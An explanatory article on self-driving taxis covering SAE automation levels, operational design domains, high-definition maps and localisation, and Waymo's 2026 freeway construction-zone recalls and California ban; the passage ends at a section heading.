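# Self-driving taxis and the people, maps and operating limits behind them

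## What a robotaxi is and who is driving it

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by a computer. Passengers book one through a phone app, as they would an Uber, and ride with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States and provided over half a million trips a week in November 2026. Tesla and Zoox (owned by Amazon) run smaller American services, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are the main operators in China.

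Each of these companies' services covers only a particular area. Most rely on detailed stored maps of that area, and staff in remote offices help when a car gets stuck. Breaking driving into its parts makes it easier to say who is driving such a car.

### The driving task and the SAE levels

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. It calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short. Part of that work is steering, braking and accelerating. The rest is watching the road and responding to it, such as noticing a cyclist, judging where the cyclist is heading and slowing down in time. Choosing a destination isn't part of the driving task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

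J3016 treats fallback separately. Fallback is what must happen when the system fails or the car meets conditions that its makers did not design it for. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

A crash in California shows why fallback needs its own name. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports the federal regulator's explanation that small rounding errors probably caused a diagnostic check to wrongly register the car as being in the wrong place. The automated system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. On that account, road conditions did not cause the shutdown, but nothing took over in time to prevent the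 crash.

SAE's levels run from 0 to 5. The ones that matter for robotaxis are 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must act when the software cannot.

| | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 | System | Person | Person |
| Level 3 | System | System | Person, when the system requests it |
| Level 4 | System | System | System |

At level 2 the person must be ready to act immediately, because the software may miss a hazard without alerting them. At level 3 the person may look away while the system drives but must be ready to take over on request. By June 2026 California had issued one company a deployment permit for a level 3 car. At level 4, within stated limits on things such as place, speed and weather, the system must reach a safe stop by itself, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. Level 5 would remove those limits, and no company runs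 a level 5 service.

The levels describe the job the maker gives the system, not how well the system does it. A level 4 car can drive badly, and a level 2 car can drive for an hour without a mistake and still be level 2, because its maker relies on the person to watch the road.

### Four arrangements that people call self-driving

The levels also don't specify who is sitting in the car. In everyday speech, "self-driving" covers at least four arrangements, which assign responsibility differently.

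The most common arrangement is a private car with level 2 automation, supervised by its owner. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known American example. The software steers and controls speed on most roads, but the owner sits in the driver's seat and must watch throughout and take over when needed.

A test car with a safety driver can look the same from the pavement, but the person at the wheel is a trained employee and the company is usually trying to build a level 4 system. California's 2018 rules require these drivers to have three years' driving experience, no more than one point on their licence and no drink-driving offence in the past ten years. According to the California State Assembly paper, as of June 2026, 36 companies held a permit for testing with a driver and six had received one for testing without a driver.

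Some robotaxis carry a company monitor. When Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, the driver's seat was empty and an employee in the front passenger seat could stop the car but had no steering wheel. The car was not driverless, though a passenger in the back might have thought so, because the employee still had the job of watching the road and intervening.

Driverless operation means that nobody, on board or elsewhere, is continuously watching the car in order to intervene. If a company moved the person monitoring the car into an office, with a live video feed of that one vehicle and a stop button, that person would still be supervising it.

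Waymo went through most of this sequence in Denver within a year. Westword (2026) reported that the company started there in September 2025 with employees behind the wheel, then moved them to the passenger seat, then sent the cars out empty. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Waymo limited driverless rides in Denver and three other new cities to its own staff. The public could ride from September.

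### What the cars rely on

Driverless operation currently depends on three kinds of support, and the one passengers encounter first is the limit on operating conditions. The company decides which roads, speeds, hours and weather its system should handle, and engineers call this set of conditions the operational design domain. The visible part is the geofence, a mapped boundary that the software will not let the car cross. The Colorado Sun (2026) found that the planned service in Denver covered most but not all of the city. The limits can also tighten, as they did in November 2026, when Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market after California barred its cars from the state's freeways.

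Most operators also give the car a stored map that is far more detailed than the one in a phone. It typically records lane edges, kerbs, crossings, stop lines and the position of traffic lights, usually to within centimetres. Engineers call this a map prior because the car has the information before its sensors detect the road. Company cars driven by people collect the data, which is one reason a launch takes months. The Denver fleet, for example, spent its early period mapping the city. The main exception is Tesla, which says it doesn't use maps of this kind.

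Every large operator also employs remote staff who can look through a car's cameras and help when the software can't resolve a situation. Usually they provide remote assistance, which means they give information or advice ("yes, that lane is closed, go round") while the automated driving system continues to do all the driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers or brakes the car in real time. Companies call these workers agents, specialists, tacticians or operators, but the titles don't reliably show which of the two jobs someone does.

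### One trip from booking to drop-off

For a rider crossing Denver in the autumn of 2026, the operating limits apply before any car moves, because the app can only offer trips that stay inside the service area. The Colorado Sun noted in September that the airport is outside it. If the trip is possible, the rider sees an estimated fare and accepts it.

An empty car then drives to the rider. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used state filings to show that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. On the way to the rider and during the trip, the software compares what the car's sensors detect with the stored map to work out the car's position and locate the lanes and traffic lights ahead. The Ojai, the electric van that Waymo uses in Denver, has 13 cameras plus radar and lidar, which measures distance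 with laser pulses. The map covers only things that stay in place, so the sensors have to detect other cars, pedestrians and obstacles such as a delivery van parked across the lane.

The rider gets in and watches the trip on a screen. If the car comes to a street where a crew is unloading a lorry and a worker is waving traffic through on the wrong side, the software may handle it alone. If it can't, the car stops and sends a request, a remote assistant looks at the camera images and answers, and the car carries on under its own control. Waymo logged 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in that quarter, well over a thousand a day. Hubbard works this out at about 4 for every 100 rides, and some of the stops must have involved empty cars, so well over nine rides in ten have none.

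The automated driving system does all the driving from pick-up to drop-off and picks a place to pull over near the destination. The rider chooses the destination, within the limits the company has set on where the car can go.

### How the industry got here

California passed a law in 2012 that let companies test automated cars with a person at the wheel, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began to permit cars without one in April 2018. The first public service opened near Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo launched its fully driverless service in 2020 (Westword, 2025).

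San Francisco was the next big test, and Waymo had a strong rival there in Cruise, owned by General Motors. In August 2023 a state commission let Cruise run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had frozen at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a crash that October, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permits. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everybody in June 2024. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's service late that year, and it never came back.

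Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with invited riders and monitors on board. Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Las Vegas that September. Waymo reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

### The position in late 2026

Published counts of Waymo's territory differ. On 17 November 2026, Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the company was in 15 US cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas.

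The launch dates explain the count of 15. Quartz listed 11 cities in July. Waymo (2026) counted 14 when it admitted its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, and Las Vegas followed on 14 September. So 15 is the number of cities where Waymo carries the public, including those where it was still letting people in gradually. The 13 probably covers only cities where anyone can download the app and ride. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had reached that stage, which would leave out Denver and Las Vegas. This is an inference from the dates, and 13 could be an old figure. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) gives a count of 16, apparently because it lists San José separately from San Francisco.

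The number of cities is a weak measure of size anyway. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passes on a Bloomberg breakdown from 1 September, before Las Vegas opened:

| Area | Waymo cars | Service area (square miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
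| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50 to just over 60 each |

More than half the cars were in two California areas, and Los Angeles had about five times as many cars per square mile as Phoenix. The areas total roughly 1,600 square miles, and in late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more across five of its markets, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

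For the size of Waymo's whole fleet, the forecasting site FutureSearch cites recall filings from November 2026 that cover 4,488 vehicles. The working fleet may be somewhat smaller, because a recall includes every affected car, whether or not it is carrying passengers that week. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which looks out of reach given the November count.

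Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026 and still said "over half a million" on 17 November. The number had probably risen by then, since weekly driverless miles grew by about half from the second quarter to late November. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. The most reliable number is for California, where state filings show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, which is more than half of any plausible national total. Herger assumes that cars in every city are as busy as those in San Francisco, so the resulting estimate of 4 million trips a month is much too high.

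Tesla's driverless cars are harder to count. When Tesla began removing monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026, it kept those cars in the same fleet as cars that still had monitors, so the total number of Tesla Robotaxis doesn't show how many are driverless. Its Houston service area was about 250 square miles in late October. Nevada's regulator has approved up to 5,000 Tesla vehicles for the county around Las Vegas and up to 1,000 for Waymo, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026). These are limits on how many vehicles each company may deploy over twelve months, though people sometimes misread them as fleet sizes.

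Zoox was already selling rides in Las Vegas when Waymo arrived. In September 2026, Zoox was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026).

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go is closest to Waymo in scale. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about what Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai, which moved its operations to China after its troubles in California, had close to 1,000 robotaxis in November 2025, and WeRide had about 750 a month earlier. All three companies were adding cars quickly, so their numbers are probably higher in December 2026.

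## Operational design domains and how their limits are set

The boundary riders see in a robotaxi app is only the geographical part of the car's operational design domain. In J3016, SAE defines the domain as the operating conditions that the makers of an automated system designed it to work in. These include weather and other surroundings, geography, time of day, and the road and traffic features that must be present or absent. Like the SAE levels, the domain describes what the makers intended, not how well the car drives.

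An operational design domain belongs to a particular system, so two cars in one fleet can have different domains. Among Waymo's cars, only those with its fifth-generation system could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel in June 2026, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

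An operational design domain is the set of combinations of road, speed, light, weather and temporary road conditions in which a company allows its cars to operate. Companies need to define combinations because the limits interact. For example, a company might allow heavy rain on 25 mph streets but not on faster roads, and separate lists of permitted weather and permitted roads couldn't express that.

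### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common vocabulary that sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes the road's lanes, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and temporary features such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, smoke or dust in the air, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users, including police cars and ambulances, and the self-driving car's own speed. An engineer using these categories can write a rainfall limit in millimetres an hour instead of "light rain".

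A written domain also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't list. If they count as allowed, the company has approved things nobody thought of, but if they count as forbidden, the car should in principle stop for anything unusual in the street.

The public versions of operational design domains are much shorter than the full ones. In September 2021 California's DMV issued permits that let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides. Cruise could use certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 mph. Waymo, which still had safety drivers in those cars, could use parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. Both companies could drive in rain and light fog.

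In California, a manufacturer names its proposed domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and a company that wants a wider domain has to go back to the DMV. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger side of the business, described this procedure in a letter about Waymo's service (CPUC, 2026).

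The California DMV approved a wider operational design domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Two maps, one for each half of the state, show the change. The lighter shading marks the newly approved area, according to the captions in the CPUC copies, and the darker shading marks the older domain. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the older domain as the San Francisco Peninsula and San José in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. The new area includes much of the rest of the Bay Area and reaches Sacramento, and in the south it runs from Santa Clarita to San Diego.

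The captions on these maps call the shaded area the "operational design domain", but shading can't show conditions such as fog or lane closures. Waymo gave no timetable for serving the new territory when it won approval, and by September 2026 its service areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles still covered a small part of the approved area shown on the maps.

The conditions in a domain also differ in how anyone finds out about them:

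| Condition | Example of a limit | Source of the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area and road type | No freeways | Stored map |
| Speed | Only roads with limits up to 65 mph | Stored map |
| Light | Night driving allowed | Clock |
| Weather | No driving in heavy fog | Forecasts and the car's sensors |
| Temporary state of the road | No closed lanes, no deep water | Road agencies' notices and the car's sensors |

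The software can look up area, road type, speed and light before a trip starts. Weather and road conditions can change during the trip, and then those limits work only if the car's sensors detect the change or somebody reports it to the car.

### Keeping the car inside

Enforcing the limits starts with route planning. The stored map is a network of road segments joined at junctions, and the route planner searches it for a good way to the destination. To keep cars off a road, the company removes its segments from the network or marks them as barred, so the planner can't choose them. When the cars lose access to a whole class of road, as Waymo's did with freeways in November 2026, most trips are still possible but some take longer.

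While the cars are out, the company watches for changes that should shrink the domain and can send a smaller one to the whole fleet. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026, after an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, and that the change reached all 3,791 affected vehicles. It was still developing the permanent fix on 6 May.

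A company can restrict service around floods without knowing where the water is, by keeping its cars off certain roads at hours when flooding is likely. The drawback is that the cars also avoid those roads on many occasions when they are dry.

California also lets officials limit where a company's fleet can operate. In an emergency such as a fire, an official can send a message that marks out an area. The manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area for as long as the official specifies, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

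The last check happens in the car. Its sensors can detect heavy rain, or fog that shortens their range, and the software compares the readings with the car's operating limits. If the car is about to leave its domain, it can take another road, end the trip early or stop. A level 4 car's last resort is a minimal risk condition. California's 2018 rules required applicants to list common conditions that their cars couldn't handle reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones, and to describe what the car would do when it met one.

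A robotaxi's operating limits can conflict with police instructions. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan, a motoring journalist, gives the example of a police officer who sends traffic on a detour that leads onto a highway the robotaxi may not use. The car must then either disobey the officer or leave its domain.

### Conditions the software doesn't recognise

All these checks use the software's estimate of the conditions, which can be wrong. Most of the time the estimate is right and the car is in conditions its makers prepared it for. Sometimes conditions move outside the domain, for example when fog thickens, and the system detects the change. The rider loses time, and the car can block a lane if it stops in a bad place, but the fallback has worked and the company knows about the problem.

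The dangerous situation is when every check passes but the software doesn't recognise something ahead. For example, a crew may have closed a freeway lane an hour ago, while the stored map still shows an ordinary lane inside the service area. The night is clear and the speed limit is unchanged. If the software misses or misreads the cones, it can't tell from any of the other limits that the lane is closed.

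A missed condition is worse than a detected one because detection triggers the car's protections. A car that detects a problem can slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant for help. Otherwise it continues at normal speed, and the people in its path may have good reason to think that no traffic is coming. Human drivers misread closures individually, for their own reasons, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so a layout that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next.

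Makers can't prevent missed closures just by making the detector more sensitive. A car that treats every cone as a closure will brake for cones left on the hard shoulder, and sudden braking on a freeway is also a hazard. Makers have to choose how many needless stops to accept for each closure the system would otherwise miss.

Better information from outside helps with only some conditions. To fence off a stretch of road, an operator needs to know where and when to do it. Planned roadworks can be fenced off in advance, although the crew may start early or move the cones. Crashes, burst water mains and police officers directing traffic at a junction can't be predicted in this way, and the nearest robotaxi may reach them before they appear on any map.

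### What happened on the freeways

Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways for years. In January 2024 it announced driverless freeway trips for its own employees in Phoenix, and on 12 November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It was the first company in the United States to offer such rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Waymo later added Miami and Austin, bringing the total to five freeway areas, Aguilar Prieto reported. Its year on the freeways involved both planned and improvised closures.

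The first events in the June recall filing happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The roadworks were scheduled in advance, and a company that has the schedule can keep its cars out of such closures. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put in measures that included better awareness of closures.

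On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were at work. Waymo says in the filing that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If it gave too much weight to other hazards, some of the cars may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway as the lesser danger, which better recognition alone wouldn't have prevented.

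Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a San Francisco couple who were riding in a robotaxi that month when it sped through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit.

Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. Recalling a robotaxi fleet is mostly paperwork and a software update, since Waymo owns the cars and nobody has to bring one to a garage. The 17 June filing covered 3,871 vehicles and 13 incidents, with no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

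Waymo rolled out the update between 16 and 29 June. It improved recognition of freeway construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo says in the filing that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. A gradual return would fit both dates.

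The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in its next recall, Waymo listed eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction.

The best-known incident of that month involved three cars in an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Its date is uncertain. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 November, which would put it among the eight incidents before Waymo's latest fix. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, and the number of cars matches the recall's entry for 9 November. The later date is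 more likely, and would mean that the Route 101 cars were on the road after the fix. Whichever date is right, three cars entered coned-off lanes after that fix.

About a day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass a police traffic break, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. In a traffic break, one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, which gives crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. No sign or cone marks a traffic break, and no schedule would have warned the company of this one.

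On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated entries into active construction zones. It said the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures after 18 May. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Surface-street service continued, as did freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel.

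Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet. Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem when it filed that recall, and the interim measure is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed a software update for it on 6 November.

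The freeway restriction was still in force at the end of November. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy, and the DMV has given no date for a decision.

The June update did not eliminate the fault, and the incident counts can't show whether it helped. The June recall covers 13 incidents in the 38 days to 18 May, and the November recall covers 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. However, Waymo's cars were driving more miles by the autumn, and the company had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. Waymo called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with a second recall for much the same fault within six months.

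School buses may be a similar case. In November, NHTSA began examining whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to keep Waymo cars from passing stopped buses that had their red lights flashing. Most of the violations came after the update.

### Following a person's directions

The hand-direction recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car followed the officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Apparently, when the software could no longer detect the officer, it acted as if the officer had stopped giving orders. A human driver would normally remember the raised hand and wait if a passing lorry blocked the view.

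Hogan argues that this part of driving was always going to be hard for robotaxis because it is social. Drivers wave each other through at stop signs and work out their own order when traffic lights fail. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one in California, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, reasoning that an officer weaving with flashing lights probably did not want to be passed.

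Self-driving software also has to determine whose hand signals to follow. If it obeys anyone who waves, a prankster can wave it through a red light, but if it requires a uniform, it may ignore a road worker. A company can't remove the problem by shrinking the domain, because a power cut can require an officer to direct traffic at any junction in the service area.

### How operators widen a domain

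Operators extend a domain in stages, as Waymo did in Denver, with more exposure and less human backup at each stage. Mapping and tests with safety drivers come first. Waymo planned to start both in its first German city in the autumn of 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Employees usually ride next, with nobody at the wheel. They are more forgiving than the public, and they can report a bad pick-up spot or a strange detour without publicity. The company then admits the public gradually. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began letting them in.

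Adding territory next to an existing service area is much faster than entering a new city, because the cars, depots and staff are already there and the new streets mostly resemble the old ones. Lambert reported that Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a single week in late October.

The testing stages can't catch everything, because some conditions are rare. If a car meets a certain awkward situation at random about once every million miles, a 100,000-mile test has a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of missing it. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would meet it about five times a week. Some faults will therefore first appear after the public launch, even if the company tested carefully.

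Rarity explains the traffic break better than it explains the closed lanes, because freeway closures are common, especially at night, and employees had been riding on freeways for nearly two years before the public could. Employees took far fewer trips, and perhaps few of those were late at night on the affected roads, but Waymo's filing doesn't explain why testing missed the fault.

### What a narrow domain is evidence of

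Supporters of the staged approach regard a narrow domain as ordinary good engineering. A company states where it has evidence that the car is safe, keeps the car there, and extends the limits as the evidence grows. It can also tighten the limits quickly when something goes wrong. Waymo barred its whole fleet from flood-prone roads on the day of the flood, long before it had better software.

Owners use Tesla's supervised software on most American roads, yet its robotaxis stay inside geofences. This suggests that the boundary depends on how much proof a maker wants before it removes the supervisor, as well as on where the software can steer. Business reasons also play a part, since a company with a few dozen cars in a city has to keep them close together or riders will wait too long, whatever the software can do.

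Sceptics see the boundary as a sign that the software can drive only in places it has been prepared for. They argue that if it could really drive, it wouldn't need months of mapping and supervised practice in each new city, just as a licensed driver from Phoenix doesn't need them in Denver. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands, its cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for.

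Waymo opened at least nine new cities to the public in 2026 and could expand an area by 50 square miles at a time, which would be hard if the software had to relearn driving street by street, as the simplest version of the sceptics' case holds. But these were mostly warm places with similar roads. Snow in Denver, where the public got access only in September, will be a harder test of whether the software can drive in new places than another suburb of Los Angeles.

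Unfamiliar territory can't explain the freeway failures, because they happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, the two places where Waymo has carried the public longest. Waymo's cars pass cones and roadworks on city streets every day, but their ability to handle them did not transfer to freeways, where the cars drove through them.

This objection is narrower than the one about new cities, and opening more cities would do less to answer it. If it is right, miles driven inside a domain are good evidence about the conditions the cars met on those miles and weak evidence about other conditions. The DMV's terms for reopening the freeways are consistent with it. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and many crash-free freeway miles would not be enough unless the cars had encountered both.

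## Detailed maps and roads that have changed

Most robotaxis carry detailed maps, which engineers call high-definition maps. When somebody repaints a road, the map's detail becomes a source of error.

### What the map holds and who makes it

One layer of the map is a 3D model of fixed objects, such as building fronts, kerbs and poles. The car uses this model to work out its position. Another layer holds lane edges, stop lines and other road features as labelled lines and points, along with speed limits and the lanes that each traffic light controls.

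Waymo (2020) wrote that it makes its maps by processing lidar recordings from its survey drives, adding labelled features, and testing the result before sending it to the fleet.

Recordings from two passes down the same street don't quite line up, because the recording car's estimate of its own position drifts. To join them, Motional, a robotaxi developer, uses graph SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which adjusts all the recorded positions until landmarks from different passes coincide.

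In San Francisco, local law limits cars to 10 mph when they pass a bus stopped beside certain marked "safety zones", so Waymo put the zones in its map. The map also marks which dropped kerbs lead to real driveways, because many shops have roller shutters that look like garage doors.

Waymo's passenger cars keep the map current. Their software compares sensor readings with the stored map. When it finds a change, it can reroute the car and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. For lasting changes, such as a new crossing, the cars upload the data automatically and mapping staff check some of it.

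### How the car finds its position

Satellite positioning is too coarse for driving in a lane. An ordinary receiver can be off by several metres, and a city lane is a little over three metres wide. Tunnels and tall buildings make the error worse. A robotaxi therefore refines its position many times a second by comparing its surroundings with the map, a process engineers call localisation.

The software begins each round by predicting the car's position from its last estimated position and from wheel and motion sensor measurements of how far it has travelled and turned since. These measurements have small errors, so the software keeps a range of possible positions and gives each one a probability.

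The software then matches the sensor readings to the map. For every possible position, it uses the map to calculate what the sensors should detect there and how likely the actual reading would be.

The last step updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. In words, a position's new probability is its predicted probability multiplied by the chance of getting this reading there, then scaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, with x for the position and z for the reading:

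P(x | z) = P(z | x) × P(x) / P(z)

P(x) comes from the prediction, P(z | x) comes from the map, and P(z) does the scaling.

Suppose the car could be at A, B or C, three points one metre apart along a lane, with C furthest forward. B is the most likely position according to the prediction. The map shows a lamp post 20 metres beyond B, but the lidar measures a post 19 metres ahead. That reading fits C best, although it could be noisy or come from a different post.

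| Position | Predicted probability | Chance of this reading | Product | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by 0.32 gives the last column. A second landmark that fits in the same way would raise C to 86%.

This calculation assumes that the map is right. If a contractor had moved the post one metre towards the car, a car at B would measure a distance of 19 metres to it, and the same sums would wrongly favour C. Real systems match thousands of lidar points at once, so a single moved post has little effect. A new row of hoardings along a street could cause more trouble.

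### The Pony.ai crash

A car that places itself in the wrong lane will apply the wrong lane's rules, so developers add checks for position errors. A false alarm from one of these checks caused the Pony.ai crash of 28 October 2021 in Fremont, California. NHTSA recorded that the car was in driverless mode, and Metro US reported that it had just turned right.

Computers store most decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so two ways of calculating the same value can give slightly different results. In standard computer arithmetic, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004. A check that this result equals 0.3 will fail unless it allows a tiny difference.

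A harmless difference of this kind wrongly triggered Pony.ai's check, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). The check shut down the automated driving system even though the car was where its software had placed it. Momentum carried the car into a street sign, but nobody was hurt.

Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected vehicles by the next day. In February 2022, NHTSA told the company it considered the fault a safety defect, which led to what the agency called the first recall of an automated driving system. By then, California had suspended the company's driverless testing permit. When the DMV let Pony.ai test again in late 2022, it required a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly paper.

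Checking the car's position is still worthwhile, since a real mismatch would be dangerous. The mistake was designing the alarm to switch off the driving system while the car was moving, which turned a rounding difference into a crash.

### What the map does for the rest of the software

Without a map, the software has to read a traffic light by searching whole camera images for a small coloured lamp, ruling out brake lights and shop signs, and then deciding which of several signals applies to the car's lane. A map lets it calculate where the signal should appear in the image and check the colour there. The map also records which lane the signal controls, so the software can look up the match between signal and lane, which is the hardest part to work out from images.

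The same applies to other drivers. Waymo gives the example of a car approaching a junction from the side. The map shows that this car has a stop sign, so if it is coming too fast to stop, the software can react early. A map also shows things the sensors can't detect at that moment, such as a stop line behind a parked lorry.

The map contains the legal paths through each junction, so the planner can choose among them and focus mostly on speed and other road users. Waymo compares this to a person driving a familiar road, who mostly needs to pay attention to whatever is different that day.

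### When a lane has moved

Suppose a city adds a cycle lane to a street over a weekend and shifts the ordinary lane, which is 3.3 metres wide, 1.2 metres to the left. On Monday a robotaxi two metres wide arrives with Friday's map, and its cameras detect the lane lines 1.2 metres from where the map shows them.

If the car follows the old centre line, its right side will be 2.2 metres from the centre of the new lane. The edge of that lane is 1.65 metres from the centre, so 55 centimetres of the car's width will be in the cycle lane.

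Following the cameras would be correct here, but camera readings can also be wrong. When road crews strip off old paint, they leave marks that can look like lane lines, especially in low sun. A car that always followed its cameras might steer along one of these marks on a street where the map was right.

| Response | If the lane has moved | If the cameras are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the map | Car drives partly in the cycle lane | Car stays in its lane |
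| Follow the cameras | Car stays in its lane | Car drifts out of its lane |
| Stop or ask for help | Car delays traffic | Car delays traffic needlessly |

The best choice depends on p, the probability that the road has changed, and on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose driving in the wrong place does 100 units of harm and stopping on a quiet street does 5. Following the map then does 100p units of harm on average, and following the cameras does 100(1 − p). Stopping does the least harm when p is between 5% and 95%.

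A stopped car is a serious hazard on a freeway. If the penalty for stopping is 40 units, stopping is the best choice only when p is between 40% and 60%, so in most cases the software has to commit to the map or the cameras. A good estimate of p therefore matters much more on a freeway. The car can also slow down for a second or two while its sensors collect more evidence, which is often better than choosing at once.

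### Detecting an out-of-date map

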